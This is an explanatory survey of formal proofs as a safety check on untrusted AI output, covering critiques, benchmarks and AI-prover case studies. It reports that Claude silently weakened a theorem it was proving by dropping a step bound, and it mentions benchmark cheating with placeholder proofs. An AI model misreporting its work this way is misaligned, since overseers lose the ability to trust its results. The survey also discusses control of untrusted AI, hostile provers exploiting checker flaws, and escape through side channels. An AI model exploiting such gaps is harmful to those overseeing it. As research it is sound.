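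The AI system returns its output with a formal proof of compliance. The person or organisation responsible for the decision then has independent checkers confirm the proof. Before acting on the output, the decision-maker records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The commitment fixes the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the checker's version and the time without revealing them. The decision-maker reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

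Their first case study is tax computation. An invented tax, simpler than any real one, is enough to show the procedure. Here *x* lists a taxpayer's filing status, wages and charitable gifts, and *y* is the tax due.

```
band(x)    = 20,000 if the taxpayer ticked "single", 30,000 if "couple"
taxable(x) = wages(x) − gifts(x)
due(x)     = 10% of taxable(x) up to band(x), plus 25% of the rest
φ(x, y)    = 1 exactly when y = due(x)
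```

Suppose the taxpayer ticks "single" and supplies a signed wage statement for 52,000 and a signed receipt for a gift of 3,000. The AI system returns 9,250. Its proof derives a taxable income of 49,000, a tax of 2,000 on the first 20,000 and a tax of 7,250 on the remaining 29,000. The checker accepts the proof, and the taxpayer records the commitment and files the return. If the AI system had used the band for couples, it would have returned 7,750, and the checker would have rejected any proof of that figure because the filing status in *x* is "single".

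The proof saves little work in this example, since the checker could calculate the tax itself. A proof would be more useful if the AI system claimed that no permitted set of choices gave a lower tax. Twenty yes-or-no choices have more than a million combinations, and a proof might rule out most of them at once.

Avni and colleagues regard the ledger as their main security contribution and claim four properties for it. *Binding* means that nobody can later substitute different contents, *hiding* means that the record doesn't reveal the contents, *temporal ordering* means that the commitment came before the action, and *audit correctness* means that an audit reaches the right verdict. Together these properties prevent people from denying which output they relied on, which a proof alone wouldn't do.

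The other two case studies are autonomous-vehicle compliance and recommendation transparency. Besides Rocq, the team uses signal temporal logic, which can express rules about quantities that change over time. For example, a rule might require a car to slow to walking pace within two seconds whenever a pedestrian is within ten metres. To make proofs easier to obtain, the team suggests that authorities publish small language models trained on example proofs for their own rules.

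The framework covers only decidable rules whose variables range over limited sets, and temporal rules over a limited period. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, and their framework does not check whether the inputs are authentic or the specification is correct. In the tax example, a forged wage statement could therefore lead to a valid proof of the wrong tax. If the tax office had typed 30,000 where it meant 20,000, the checker would accept the wrong tax for many single taxpayers.

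### The argument as five premises

These proposals differ in scope, but all conclude that people can safely use the output of an AI system they don't trust. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. AI systems can find the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro admitted in 2023 that no AI system was yet good enough, but expected one soon.
2. Checking stays cheap. A checker can be short and run in time proportional to the length of the proof, but this helps only if the proofs themselves don't become enormous.
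3. The properties that matter have certificates. Someone must be able to state the property formally, and it must have a proof short enough to find and check.
4. The checker holds. It must stay sound even when the prover is searching for bugs in it. Lean (2026) has a public site for independently written kernels, because disagreements between them expose errors.
5. The statement is the right one. The specification must say what people meant, and any world model must be accurate enough for the purpose.

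People may be tempted to stop insisting on proofs if AI systems can't find them, checking takes too long, or no short certificate exists. If the checker or the statement being proved has a flaw, greater capability could help a hostile AI system find it, so the claim that a better prover is no more dangerous depends on both being right.

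## The case that proofs will cover too little of what matters

The best-known sceptics of provable safety doubt that the theorems AI systems prove will be about the things people fear, though they don't doubt that the systems will learn to prove theorems. Their doubt challenges the premises that the important properties have certificates and that the statement proved is the right one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, discusses two critiques as the most substantive. They are Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dickson argues that it won't give strong guarantees in the near term against the most serious AI threats.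 Omohundro answered both at length.

### A proof needs a model of the world

Dickson first argues that people can prove things only about symbols, such as programs and equations. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to get a guarantee that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The guarantee didn't cover the descent itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes around 20 percent of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40.

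A proof about the world also needs a model of the world. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people requires simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Disinformation looks even harder to model. A chatbot's developers can't know who will read an answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

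Omohundro first replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens under ordinary conditions, and that engineers have reliable models built on top of it. This doesn't answer the argument, because knowing the laws doesn't give anyone a model they can compute with. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that engineers make different approximations for each application, and that nobody could work out how water freezes under high pressure from the fundamental laws alone.

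His second reply, that a proof doesn't need a simulation, is better. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. The first equation below describes the weight's motion, where *m* is its mass, *k* is the spring's stiffness and *x* is the distance from the resting position. The second defines its energy.

```
m·x″ = −k·x
E = ½·m·(x′)² + ½·k·x²
```

The rate at which *E* changes is *x*′ · (*m*·*x*″ + *k*·*x*), and the first line makes the bracket zero. So *E* never changes, and the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting position. Two lines of algebra prove this limit for all time, whereas a simulation could cover only a finite period. Dickson therefore overstates what a proof requires. But the proof holds only as long as the spring obeys the equation, and one critic doubted that anything as complicated as a neural network can be simplified so neatly.

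When engineers don't know the exact equation for a system, they can use an *over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by between 4 and 9 metres per second each second. At the weakest braking, it stops in 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres, so it always stops within that distance. The proof doesn't require the exact braking force, but it no longer applies if the road is icy and the braking falls below 4.

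Human behavior is much harder to over-approximate than the behavior of brakes. Ammann wrote that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, so that talking to them directly is no longer safe. A reader of her post asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. A model in which people might do anything would be sound, but nothing useful would follow from it. The reader also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if such systems were limited to tasks with checkable answers.

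ARIA, a British government agency that funds research in this area, is more optimistic in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024). It expects that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. Dickson's claim is about the near term, so both could be right.

### Replies that change the question

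Omohundro suggested that an AI system designing a bridge could supply a proof in Lean that the design follows the engineers' rules. A critic replied that he himself could follow all the rules and still build a bridge that falls down, because engineers wrote them for builders who want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. The proof would still let anyone confirm that a design follows the rules without trusting the expert who approved it, but it wouldn't show that the bridge is safe.

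He argued similarly about DNA. He said that he had never proposed software that works out which sequences are harmful. In his proposal, a biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesizer would provably make nothing without a signature. This requires a model of the machine but not of the human body, so it avoids Dickson's objection. The board would still have to judge what is harmful, and a laboratory with a new sequence would have to wait for its approval.

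One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, since the proposals included machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The criticism is only partly fair, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes that a verifier show that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection to that proposal still stands.

### Collecting the facts and keeping them current

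Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state of the system it describes. Dickson notes that Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and that people still had to correct the map by hand. At the same rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

The facts a proof relies on also have to stay true. If a DNA synthesizer comes with a proof, the buyer needs to know that the proof describes their actual machine and that the machine has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Dickson thinks this would take continual physical inspections. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't make such inspections, so they can't tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering.

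The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. Omohundro saw this as the kind of failure that better design should prevent. A commenter replied that for a voyage to be safe, engineers have to design a safe ship, managers have to approve it without removing safety features, the shipyard has to follow the plans, the crew has to follow the manuals, and nothing unforeseen can happen. Provable design helps with the first of these, but the commenter suspected that most accidents come from the others.

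Omohundro's answer was to extend proofs to the other steps, using tamper-proof sensors and trustworthy records of how each part was made and maintained. This narrows the problem, but a cryptographic signature can show only that nobody altered a reading after the sensor took it, not that the sensor measured the right thing. The blog Bayesian Investor noted in a 2023 review of the proposal that Tegmark and Omohundro list sensor reliability as an open problem and aim only to improve it.

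Dickson's argument is weaker for a device with few parts that rarely change, such as a lock. But even computers don't always match their models. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until nearby bits flip, which can reveal cryptographic keys. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would not rule out this attack. Omohundro brought up the attack himself and wants formal models of the electronics as well as the software.

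### Small digital successes

Dickson also argues that if proofs about physical systems were practical, they would be so valuable that we would already have examples. The closest one in the discussion was a formal verification, published in 2015, of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. According to a commenter who read the paper, the researchers proved only part of the problem, analysed other parts with simulations, and assumed that the aircraft had no mechanical faults and responded correctly to the advice. Chip designers have used formal methods for years, but mostly on small parts of a chip, and they still test whole designs by simulation. In one case, proving that a circuit divides correctly took 7.5 hours of computing.

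Omohundro thinks this is because of the tools, which mostly search through cases. In his view, a competent engineer already has an argument for why the whole chip works. A formal version of such an argument is typically four to ten times as long as the informal one. If AI systems can write these formal versions, proofs could cover much larger designs. That seems plausible where the engineer's argument is complete and correct, but designers often rely on testing because they don't have such an argument.

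Signal Shot, a public project presented in a June 2026 Lean talk, will test the "small" part of the objection. It aims to verify the protocol behind the messaging app Signal and its Rust implementation. The partners are Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation (where Tegmark works) and the organisation that develops Lean. Success would show that proofs can cover widely used software, but Signal is entirely digital.

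### Writing code that is easy to verify

Sceptics sometimes argue that software in general can't be verified. They cite results like the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify software in general. People can ask an AI system for a program that does the job and is easy to verify, and reject anything else.

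He gives the example of a program that searches for the solution to a logic problem. The search may take a second or a century, and usually nobody can prove which, but the prover can set a time limit on the search.

```
repeat at most 1,000,000 times:
    take one short step of the search
    if there is a candidate and it passes the test:
        return the candidate
return "no answer"
```

Proving that this program stops requires only the limit and the fact that each step and each test finishes, and proving that it never returns a wrong answer requires only the test. Neither proof depends on how the search chooses its steps, so that part can be arbitrarily complicated. However, the program sometimes stops without an answer. The packet filters of 1996 involved a similar tradeoff, since they could only jump forwards. Aircraft designers also keep safety-critical software small and physically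 separate from the entertainment system, which contains most of the code.

So the reply does answer the objection from impossibility theorems, which concern every program. It also applies to a more recent result. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, but a prover that chooses its own program can avoid the hard cases.

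However, the prover doesn't control the other systems that a program interacts with. One commenter imagined a program that accidentally triggers an unknown bug in a remote database server by sending it a series of ordinary requests. To prove that the program never does this, the prover would need the code of every system that the program might contact. Simplifying the program doesn't help, because the bug is in someone else's software. The program's owner could forbid it to contact anything, which would make it much less useful, or everyone else could replace their servers with verified ones.

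Omohundro wants the second option, which is a far bigger project than asking AI systems for proofs. He doesn't expect anyone to start rebuilding infrastructure on this scale until after large AI-powered attacks, and he thinks people may die during the transition.

The reply also doesn't cover the inner workings of large neural networks, as Omohundro accepts. Bayesian Investor added that developers have to run a neural network to train it, and they can't prove it safe beforehand. If powerful chips ran only proven software, training would stop unless someone could prove that nothing dangerous gets out of the training run. The blogger still gave the strategy about a 50 percent chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world required it.

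### Proofs as one layer of defence

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, takes a position between the two sides. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, he distinguishes two ways for software to fail. It can violate its specification, as when a door lock opens for the wrong code, or it can meet a specification that isn't what the owner wanted, as when the lock opens for a thief who has learned the right code. A proof prevents only the first kind of failure. Proofs also don't stop attacks through side channels, such as the time a program takes or the power it uses, when the specification doesn't cover them.

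Dougherty therefore treats proofs as one layer of defence among several. He would use them for common security software such as SSH, which lets people log in to remote computers, because stronger infrastructure would also slow down an escaped AI system. He thinks specifications work best for pure functions, which compute a result from their inputs and do nothing else, and that those for human values or mechanical engineering would have loopholes that a capable system could exploit. Omohundro told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world, but he has accepted that for some time people will have to combine verified components in unverified ways.

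Dougherty's own experiment is a prototype he calls formal confinement. The user gives a precondition and a postcondition, and the AI system has to return a program with a Lean proof that if the precondition holds at the start and the program finishes, the postcondition holds at the end. Only programs with a valid proof leave the box. The programs are written in Imp, a tiny teaching language. One such task, though not one of his, would be to copy a number by counting up to it.

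```
precondition:   x ≥ 0
program:        y := 0; while y < x do y := y + 1
postcondition:  y = x
```

The proof uses the invariant *y* ≤ *x*. This holds after the first instruction because *x* is at least 0. Each pass runs only if *y* is less than *x*, so adding 1 can't make *y* greater than *x*. When the loop ends, *y* is not less than *x*, so by the invariant the two are equal.

The prototype also draws on rules that the computer scientist Butler Lampson set out in 1973 for stopping a program from leaking information. One rule is that a confined program may call only other confined programs. Dougherty says his setting is so restricted that it meets the rules with almost no extra work, so the experiment tests proof-writing more than confinement.

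He measured the *verification burden*, the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. It ranged from 1.5 to 4.2, so a program that took 1,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) to write needed another 1,500 to 4,200 for its proof. He estimates a burden of about 5 for the people who verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

Dougherty's published summary gives few details, and he has said that he measured the burden only on toy problems. A ratio like this also leaves out any task for which the AI system never found a proof. According to an attendee's notes on his June 2025 talk in Toronto (*Toronto AI Safety Meetup*, 2025), the method didn't work well on the frontier models of the time. Dougherty left two harder tests for future work, using realistic programming languages and asking models to write deliberately subversive code.

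The burden matters because research on controlling untrusted AI systems usually assumes that the defenders have less computing power than the system they are guarding against. At a burden of 4, defenders who wrote the proofs would need four times as much computing power as the system used to write the code. Proof-carrying code gives this job to the producer, so a company running the AI system still pays for the tokens but can have the untrusted system write the proofs.

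The talk's announcement, *AI Safety Thursdays—Formal Containment*, promised "a narrow form of enforceable safety", which is a fair description. Dougherty thinks that an arbitrary superintelligence could probably still escape through side channels. He is betting that AI systems will become far better than people at writing proofs before they become that dangerous.

### Questions that evidence could answer

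- How many past attacks and accidents would verified software have prevented? Investigators could separate those that came from software flaws from those that came from stolen passwords, poor maintenance or a specification that asked for the wrong thing.
- Can a physical device with a safety proof withstand people who are trying to break it? Someone could build a synthesizer that accepts only signed sequences and pay experts to defeat it.
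- What fraction of economically valuable work has a specification that people can write down and check?
- How much speed and usefulness do people lose when they accept only programs that are easy to verify?
- Does the verification burden stay in single figures when AI systems move from Imp to large programs in ordinary languages?
- Will AI systems become reliable at writing proofs before they become good at exploiting side channels? Researchers could track both abilities in each new model.

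## Whether AI provers can supply proofs for real software

Dougherty's experiment used a toy programming language, but the case for demanding proofs assumes that AI systems can also write them for software that people use. Since 2024, researchers have tried this with file handling, bug fixes in Python libraries, a compiler and cryptographic code.

### Proofs with code completions

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, applied the proof-carrying code protocol to language models and called the result *proof-carrying code completions*. The company that runs the model is the producer, and the programmer who asks for code is the host. The model returns its code with a proof of safety, and the programmer's computer checks the proof. This protects the programmer from the model's mistakes and from tampering.

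Most programmers can't write logical formulas, so they pick a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`", and can reuse it for any number of requests. In the design, a verification-condition generator turns the property into preconditions on the functions that open, read and write files, and the generated code can reach the file system only through those functions. The prototype uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and also puts preconditions on its function for joining a folder to a filename.

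```
method Join(p: path, f: file) returns (result: path)
  requires !has_dangerous_pattern(p)
  requires !has_dangerous_pattern(f)
```

Dafny rejects any code that calls `Join` unless it can prove that neither argument contains a dangerous pattern. It checks each call separately, so a programmer can verify a fragment before the rest of the program exists.

In the team's one case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a filename to the path of a fixed folder. Its Python version just joined the two, so a filename containing `../` could lead out of the folder to private files. Its Dafny version passed the verifier at the first attempt and cost about 11 cents. However, it passed because GPT-4 added a precondition that the filename contain no dangerous pattern. Any code that calls the function now has to prove this, so if a user types the filename, another part of the program has to check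 it. The comparison also favours Dafny, because the Python prompt didn't mention safety. Kamran and colleagues wrote the preconditions by hand, since they hadn't yet built the generator.

### Why success rates differ between languages

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of vericoding, run by a team that includes Tegmark, who advocates the method. One task is to write a function that adds two numbers written as lists of bits. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two numbers. The model usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each. A script rejected known ways of cheating, such as using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

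| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Rust with the verifier Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

The team's headline figures are in the last column, so they overstate what any one model could do. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had specifications poorly translated from another language. Most of the tasks also need fewer than 100 lines.

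The languages differ mainly in how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints such as loop invariants to the program, and the verifier computes verification conditions that a solver tries to prove. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself, although tactics can fill in some of the steps. Dafny and Verus are more convenient for the model, but the recipient has to run the solver and trust it, whereas checking a Lean proof requires only the kernel.

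Models find Verus harder than Dafny partly because Verus checks machine arithmetic. Suppose a function returns *x* + 1, and the specification requires the result to be greater than *x*. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so the solver proves this immediately. In the Rust code that Verus checks, an unsigned 32-bit integer can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so the function fails verification until the model rules out that value or handles it separately. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so models have seen fewer examples of it.

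Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's score is low mostly because models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, add that people have written a great deal about proving theorems but almost nothing about proving programs correct. Each program also defines its own functions, for which no library of lemmas exists. Lean's users normally see what remains to be proved after every step, but the models in the benchmark got feedback only a few times per task.

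Lean scores have since risen sharply. The benchmark included 189 Lean tasks from an earlier collection called Verina, and the nine models together solved 25 percent of them. In *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a partly overlapping team gave newer models Lean tools and up to $30 and three hours per task. The best model solved 72 percent without special instructions and 77 percent when it planned the program and proof together. The set-ups differ too much to separate the effect of better models from that of more feedback and money.

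Scores are much lower on tasks that resemble real software. Li and colleagues took 108 open-source libraries and asked for several functions from each, with theorems that connect them. For a library that stores configuration settings, one theorem requires a lookup to return the value just stored, and another requires a higher-priority setting to override a lower one. The best score was 22 percent, from a single run.

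### Bug fixes in real projects

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) turns 500 real bug reports from Python projects into verification tasks. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of a histogram because it calculated the plot's boundary from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the boundary and each side of the boundary to touch at least one point. The second condition rules out boundaries that are too large.

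Verifying a whole project would be impractical, so the proofs cover only new or changed code. An axiom describes each existing function that this code calls, and the team tested these axioms on many inputs. The proofs are about a version of the fix written in the verifier's own language, and language models check whether that version matches the Python patch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof about the patch itself.

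In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0 percent of the bugs according to the projects' hidden tests. An AI auditor then found inputs on which 134 of the 425 successful patches, almost a third, behaved differently from the official fix. When Claude received a correct formal specification, its score on the hidden tests rose to 95.1 percent, averaged over three verifiers. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the score to 88.2 percent. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered the average by only 0.9 points.

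When Claude had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. For these fixes, which change 14 lines on average, the main obstacle is therefore now writing the specification rather than finding the proof. The team's own specifications came from a process that could see the official fix and the hidden tests, which aren't available when a bug is new.

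Some code changes can't be specified with conditions on inputs and outputs. In a harder set of 266 tasks, 22 had fixes that only renamed or moved code, or made other changes that such conditions can't describe.

### Larger proofs

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used the coding agent Claude Code to verify a step of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The step gives every intermediate result a name, so `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in f y`. The proof shows that if the original program finishes with a value, the translated program finishes with a matching value. It took about 96 hours and has 7,783 lines of Rocq, although the paper's introduction gives the length as about 6,000. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for a closely related step, but they also had to invent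 the technique.

Claude had that earlier proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou divided the work into phases, chose which case to do next, occasionally explained the reasoning in English, and corrected two commands near the end. Claude often worked alone for hours. Its first version of the main theorem was too weak for the induction because it didn't allow for arbitrary code running after the translated program. In `let y = g x in f y`, for example, the proof needs a fact about `g x` that holds whatever code runs next. Claude generalized the theorem when Paraskevopoulou pointed out the problem.

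The theorem doesn't cover programs that run forever. For those, the earlier proof showed that whenever the original program exceeds a budget of steps, the translated one exceeds a budget at least as large. Claude found that this is false for the new translation. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original language and two in the translation, so with a budget of two, only the original runs out. When Claude first ran into this problem, it removed the step bound from the statement it was proving without saying so. Paraskevopoulou noticed the change only during the proof of the top-level theorem. A host that fixes the top-level theorem has some protection, because a weakened lemma may no longer be enough to prove it.

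In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 used Rocq to build an interpreter for a simple processor's 47 instructions within 30 minutes, with no human help after it received the requirements. The same set-up failed with Dafny, even though Dafny had the highest score in the vericoding benchmark. Fang and Xiong think this is because Rocq shows what remains to be proved, while Dafny's solver often ran out of time. This is plausible, but they compared only one run of each. Claude also chose which properties to prove, and the code that connects the interpreter to the outside world has no proof.

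In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) worked on cryptographic code already in use. Their tools translate Rust into Lean, people write the specifications, and both people and AI systems write the proofs. One function, from the Plonky3 library, decides how far to shrink some data in the next round of a cryptographic check. It returns the smallest of these limits: a fixed maximum, the distance to the final size and, if more data is due to join, the distance to that point. The AI prover Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the fixed maximum or the distance to the final size. The core of each proof is that "if *a* < *b*, return *a*, otherwise return *b*" never gives more than either number. As written, though, the theorem about the final size covers only rounds where no more data is due to join.

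Four of the six theorems about this function were still unproved when Klaus and colleagues published. People also had to find loop invariants, choose axioms for outside code and guide the harder algebra. When the tools couldn't translate the production code, the team verified a simpler rewrite. They conclude that AI provers raised their productivity but "did not change the fundamental shape of the verification effort."

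These cases give only rough figures for the cost of a proof.

| Case | Code | Proof | Time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a filename to a folder | 9 lines of Dafny | no separate proof | 11 cents |
| Final-size limit for the Plonky3 function | 16 lines of Rust | 34 lines of Lean | not reported |
| Processor interpreter | 2,848 lines of generated C++ | 1,859 lines of Rocq, including the program | under 30 minutes |
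| Step of the CertiCoq compiler | not reported | 7,783 lines of Rocq | about 96 hours |

The Plonky3 proof is about twice as long as the function and establishes only one simple property. The Cedar proofs have about 3.4 lines for each line of the model. The interpreter's figures don't give a comparable ratio because a tool generated the C++ from the Rocq program. Paraskevopoulou didn't record how many of the 96 hours involved human work.

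### What a failed proof means

Many of the failures occur because the prover needs a statement stronger than the specification, and the task does not supply one. Li and colleagues illustrate this in *P³* with a program that finds the largest number in a list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every item. One natural program goes through the list and keeps the largest number seen so far.

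```
best := first item
for each remaining item y:
    best := max(best, y)
return best
```

The program is correct, but a direct induction on the list fails because the specification doesn't mention `best`. The proof needs the more general claim that, from any starting value *s*, the loop returns either *s* or one of the remaining items, and that the result is at least as large as all of them. This claim is easy to prove because after one step the loop starts again from max(*s*, *y*), but a prover that doesn't find it gets stuck. Claude's first theorem about CertiCoq was also not general enough, and Necula and Lee found in 1996 that invariants were the main obstacle.

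A proof may be missing because the code is unsafe, like a function that accepts any filename, because the prover hasn't found the invariant for correct code, or because the proof is too long for the prover's skill or budget. A rule that demands proofs rejects the code in every case. Weak provers probably account for many rejections. On the Verina tasks, the newer models solved at least 98 that all nine of the 2025 models had failed, so those tasks were solvable. All 108 libraries also have working code that satisfied the specifications on the projects' own tests, yet the best system failed on 78 percent of the libraries.

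A counterexample can sometimes show that a program is wrong. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li and colleagues test each proposed lemma on random inputs and discard any that fails. An input that violates the specification shows that the program is wrong, but if it violates only a lemma, the program may still be right, as with CertiCoq's step budget. If no test fails, it remains unknown whether the program is correct.

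As Omohundro proposed, the prover can also switch to a program that is easier to verify. One task in *P³* was to delete an item from a balanced search tree, a structure that keeps data sorted for fast lookup. An agent that tried to repair the tree in place wrote 6,344 lines without completing the proof. Another rebuilt the tree from the remaining items and finished in 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes. But programs that are easy to verify can be slow. Li and colleagues had to add instructions about speed because agents could otherwise meet a specification with a program that takes exponential time.

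For some properties, developers can use Necula and Lee's fallback of adding a run-time test. The file function can reject any name that contains `..`, and the list program can compare its answer with every item before returning it. This works when the test runs quickly and users can tolerate an occasional refusal. It's much less useful for a compiler, which would have to show that its output behaves like the source program on every input.

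## Checking solver certificates that run to terabytes

The AI-written proofs described so far run to thousands of lines, but some certificates from satisfiability (SAT) solvers, ordinary programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, run to hundreds of terabytes. *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* describes a competition track for such certificates that existed by 2005, so there are two decades of evidence on whether checking still takes little computation as proofs grow.

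### Refuting four clauses

A SAT solver works with variables that are either true or false. A *clause* lists variables, any of which may be negated, and requires at least one entry to be true. A formula is a set of clauses that must all hold. The following formula has two variables and four clauses.

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
```

When a formula has a solution, that solution is the certificate, and the checker confirms that it satisfies every clause. This formula has no solution, so the solver must produce a different kind of certificate.

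A *resolution* step takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines their remaining entries into a new clause. Clauses 1 and 2 give the clause "x", because clause 1 requires *x* if *y* is false and clause 2 requires it if *y* is true. Clauses 3 and 4 give "not x" in the same way. Resolving "x" with "not x" leaves the *empty clause*, which has no entries. Nothing can satisfy the empty clause, and each new clause follows from earlier ones, so the original formula has no solution. A derivation that ends in the empty clause is a *refutation*.

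Resolution proofs are easy to check, but they are large and hard for solvers to produce. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, the annual solver contest stopped accepting them because nobody had shown interest in submitting one for years. Solvers now record the clauses they derive and omit the resolution steps.

### DRAT and LRAT

The standard format, DRAT, lists the new clauses in order. To check the clause "x", the checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so *x* must be true. DRAT doesn't mention clauses 1 and 2, so the checker has to find them. That is easy with four clauses, but Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues warn in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) that a single step in a real proof may involve thousands of forced values, and the checker has to search the formula for each one.

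LRAT removes the search by numbering every clause and giving each new one a list of *hints*, the clauses the checker needs, in the order it needs them. Here are both kinds of certificate for the four clauses, using hints from *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) and one extra step.

```
DRAT                     LRAT
x                        5: x        hints 1, 2
delete  x or y           delete 1, 2
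delete  x or not y
y                        6: y        hints 5, 3
empty clause             7: empty    hints 5, 3, 4
```

To check the last line, the LRAT checker reads clause 5, which makes *x* true, then clause 3, which makes *y* true, then clause 4, which those values make false.

Both formats also allow steps that add a clause the formula doesn't imply, as long as the clause can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. Suppose the task is to divide people into two teams, and the rules treat the teams alike. The solver can halve the search by adding "Ann is in the first team", because any solution that puts her in the second team still works with the teams swapped.

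*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) measured how much hints speed up checking on 280 proofs, using a simpler forerunner of LRAT. DRAT-trim, the usual checker for DRAT, took more than 30 hours. A C program that followed hints took 14 minutes, and the same method fits into 25 lines of Python. But a modified version of DRAT-trim first had to do the search that produced the hints, so the 14 minutes exclude most of the computing time.

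The obvious remedy is for the solver to write the hints itself, since it knows which clauses it used. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, found that writing LRAT instead of DRAT increased CaDiCaL's running time by about 5 percent, although Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had expected a significant slowdown. On 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 competition, producing and checking an LRAT proof added an average of 30 percent to solving time, compared with 180 percent for DRAT.

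### Deleting, trimming and splitting

The lines that delete clauses save memory and time. Once the solver has derived "x", the checker no longer needs clauses 1 and 2 and can discard them. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, deletion alone made the formally verified checker more than ten times faster on the larger proofs. A prover can't get a false proof accepted by deleting clauses, because removing a requirement never makes a formula harder to satisfy. If it deletes a clause that a later step needs, the checker rejects the proof.

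*Trimming* removes steps that the refutation never uses. In the example, clause 7 relies on clauses 5, 3 and 4, so step 6 is true but unnecessary. Real proofs contain many such steps because, as *Even shorter proofs without new variables* (2023) explains, solvers log nearly every clause they learn before it is clear which ones the refutation will need. A trimming tool starts from the empty clause, marks the clauses it depends on, then the clauses those depend on, and so on, and discards the rest. Pollitt and colleagues' tool, Lrat-Trim, often made proofs two or three times smaller. It cut some Sudoku proofs to 1 percent of their size, but other proofs needed more than 80 percent of their clauses.

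The trimming tool works backwards through the proof, so it has to keep the whole proof in memory. A checker that reads forwards needs no more memory than the solver did, but it has to check the useless steps too.

The practical way to handle the largest problems is to split them into cases. The four clauses can be split on *x*. If *x* is true, clauses 3 and 4 require both *y* and "not y", and if *x* is false, clauses 1 and 2 do. Each case has its own short refutation, which a separate machine can find and check. The checker also needs a proof that the cases cover every possibility. Coverage is trivial to prove here, but with a million cases of different shapes it needs its own certificate. Researchers call this method *cube-and-conquer*, where a cube is a list of assumptions that defines one case.

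### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple. Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize for the answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

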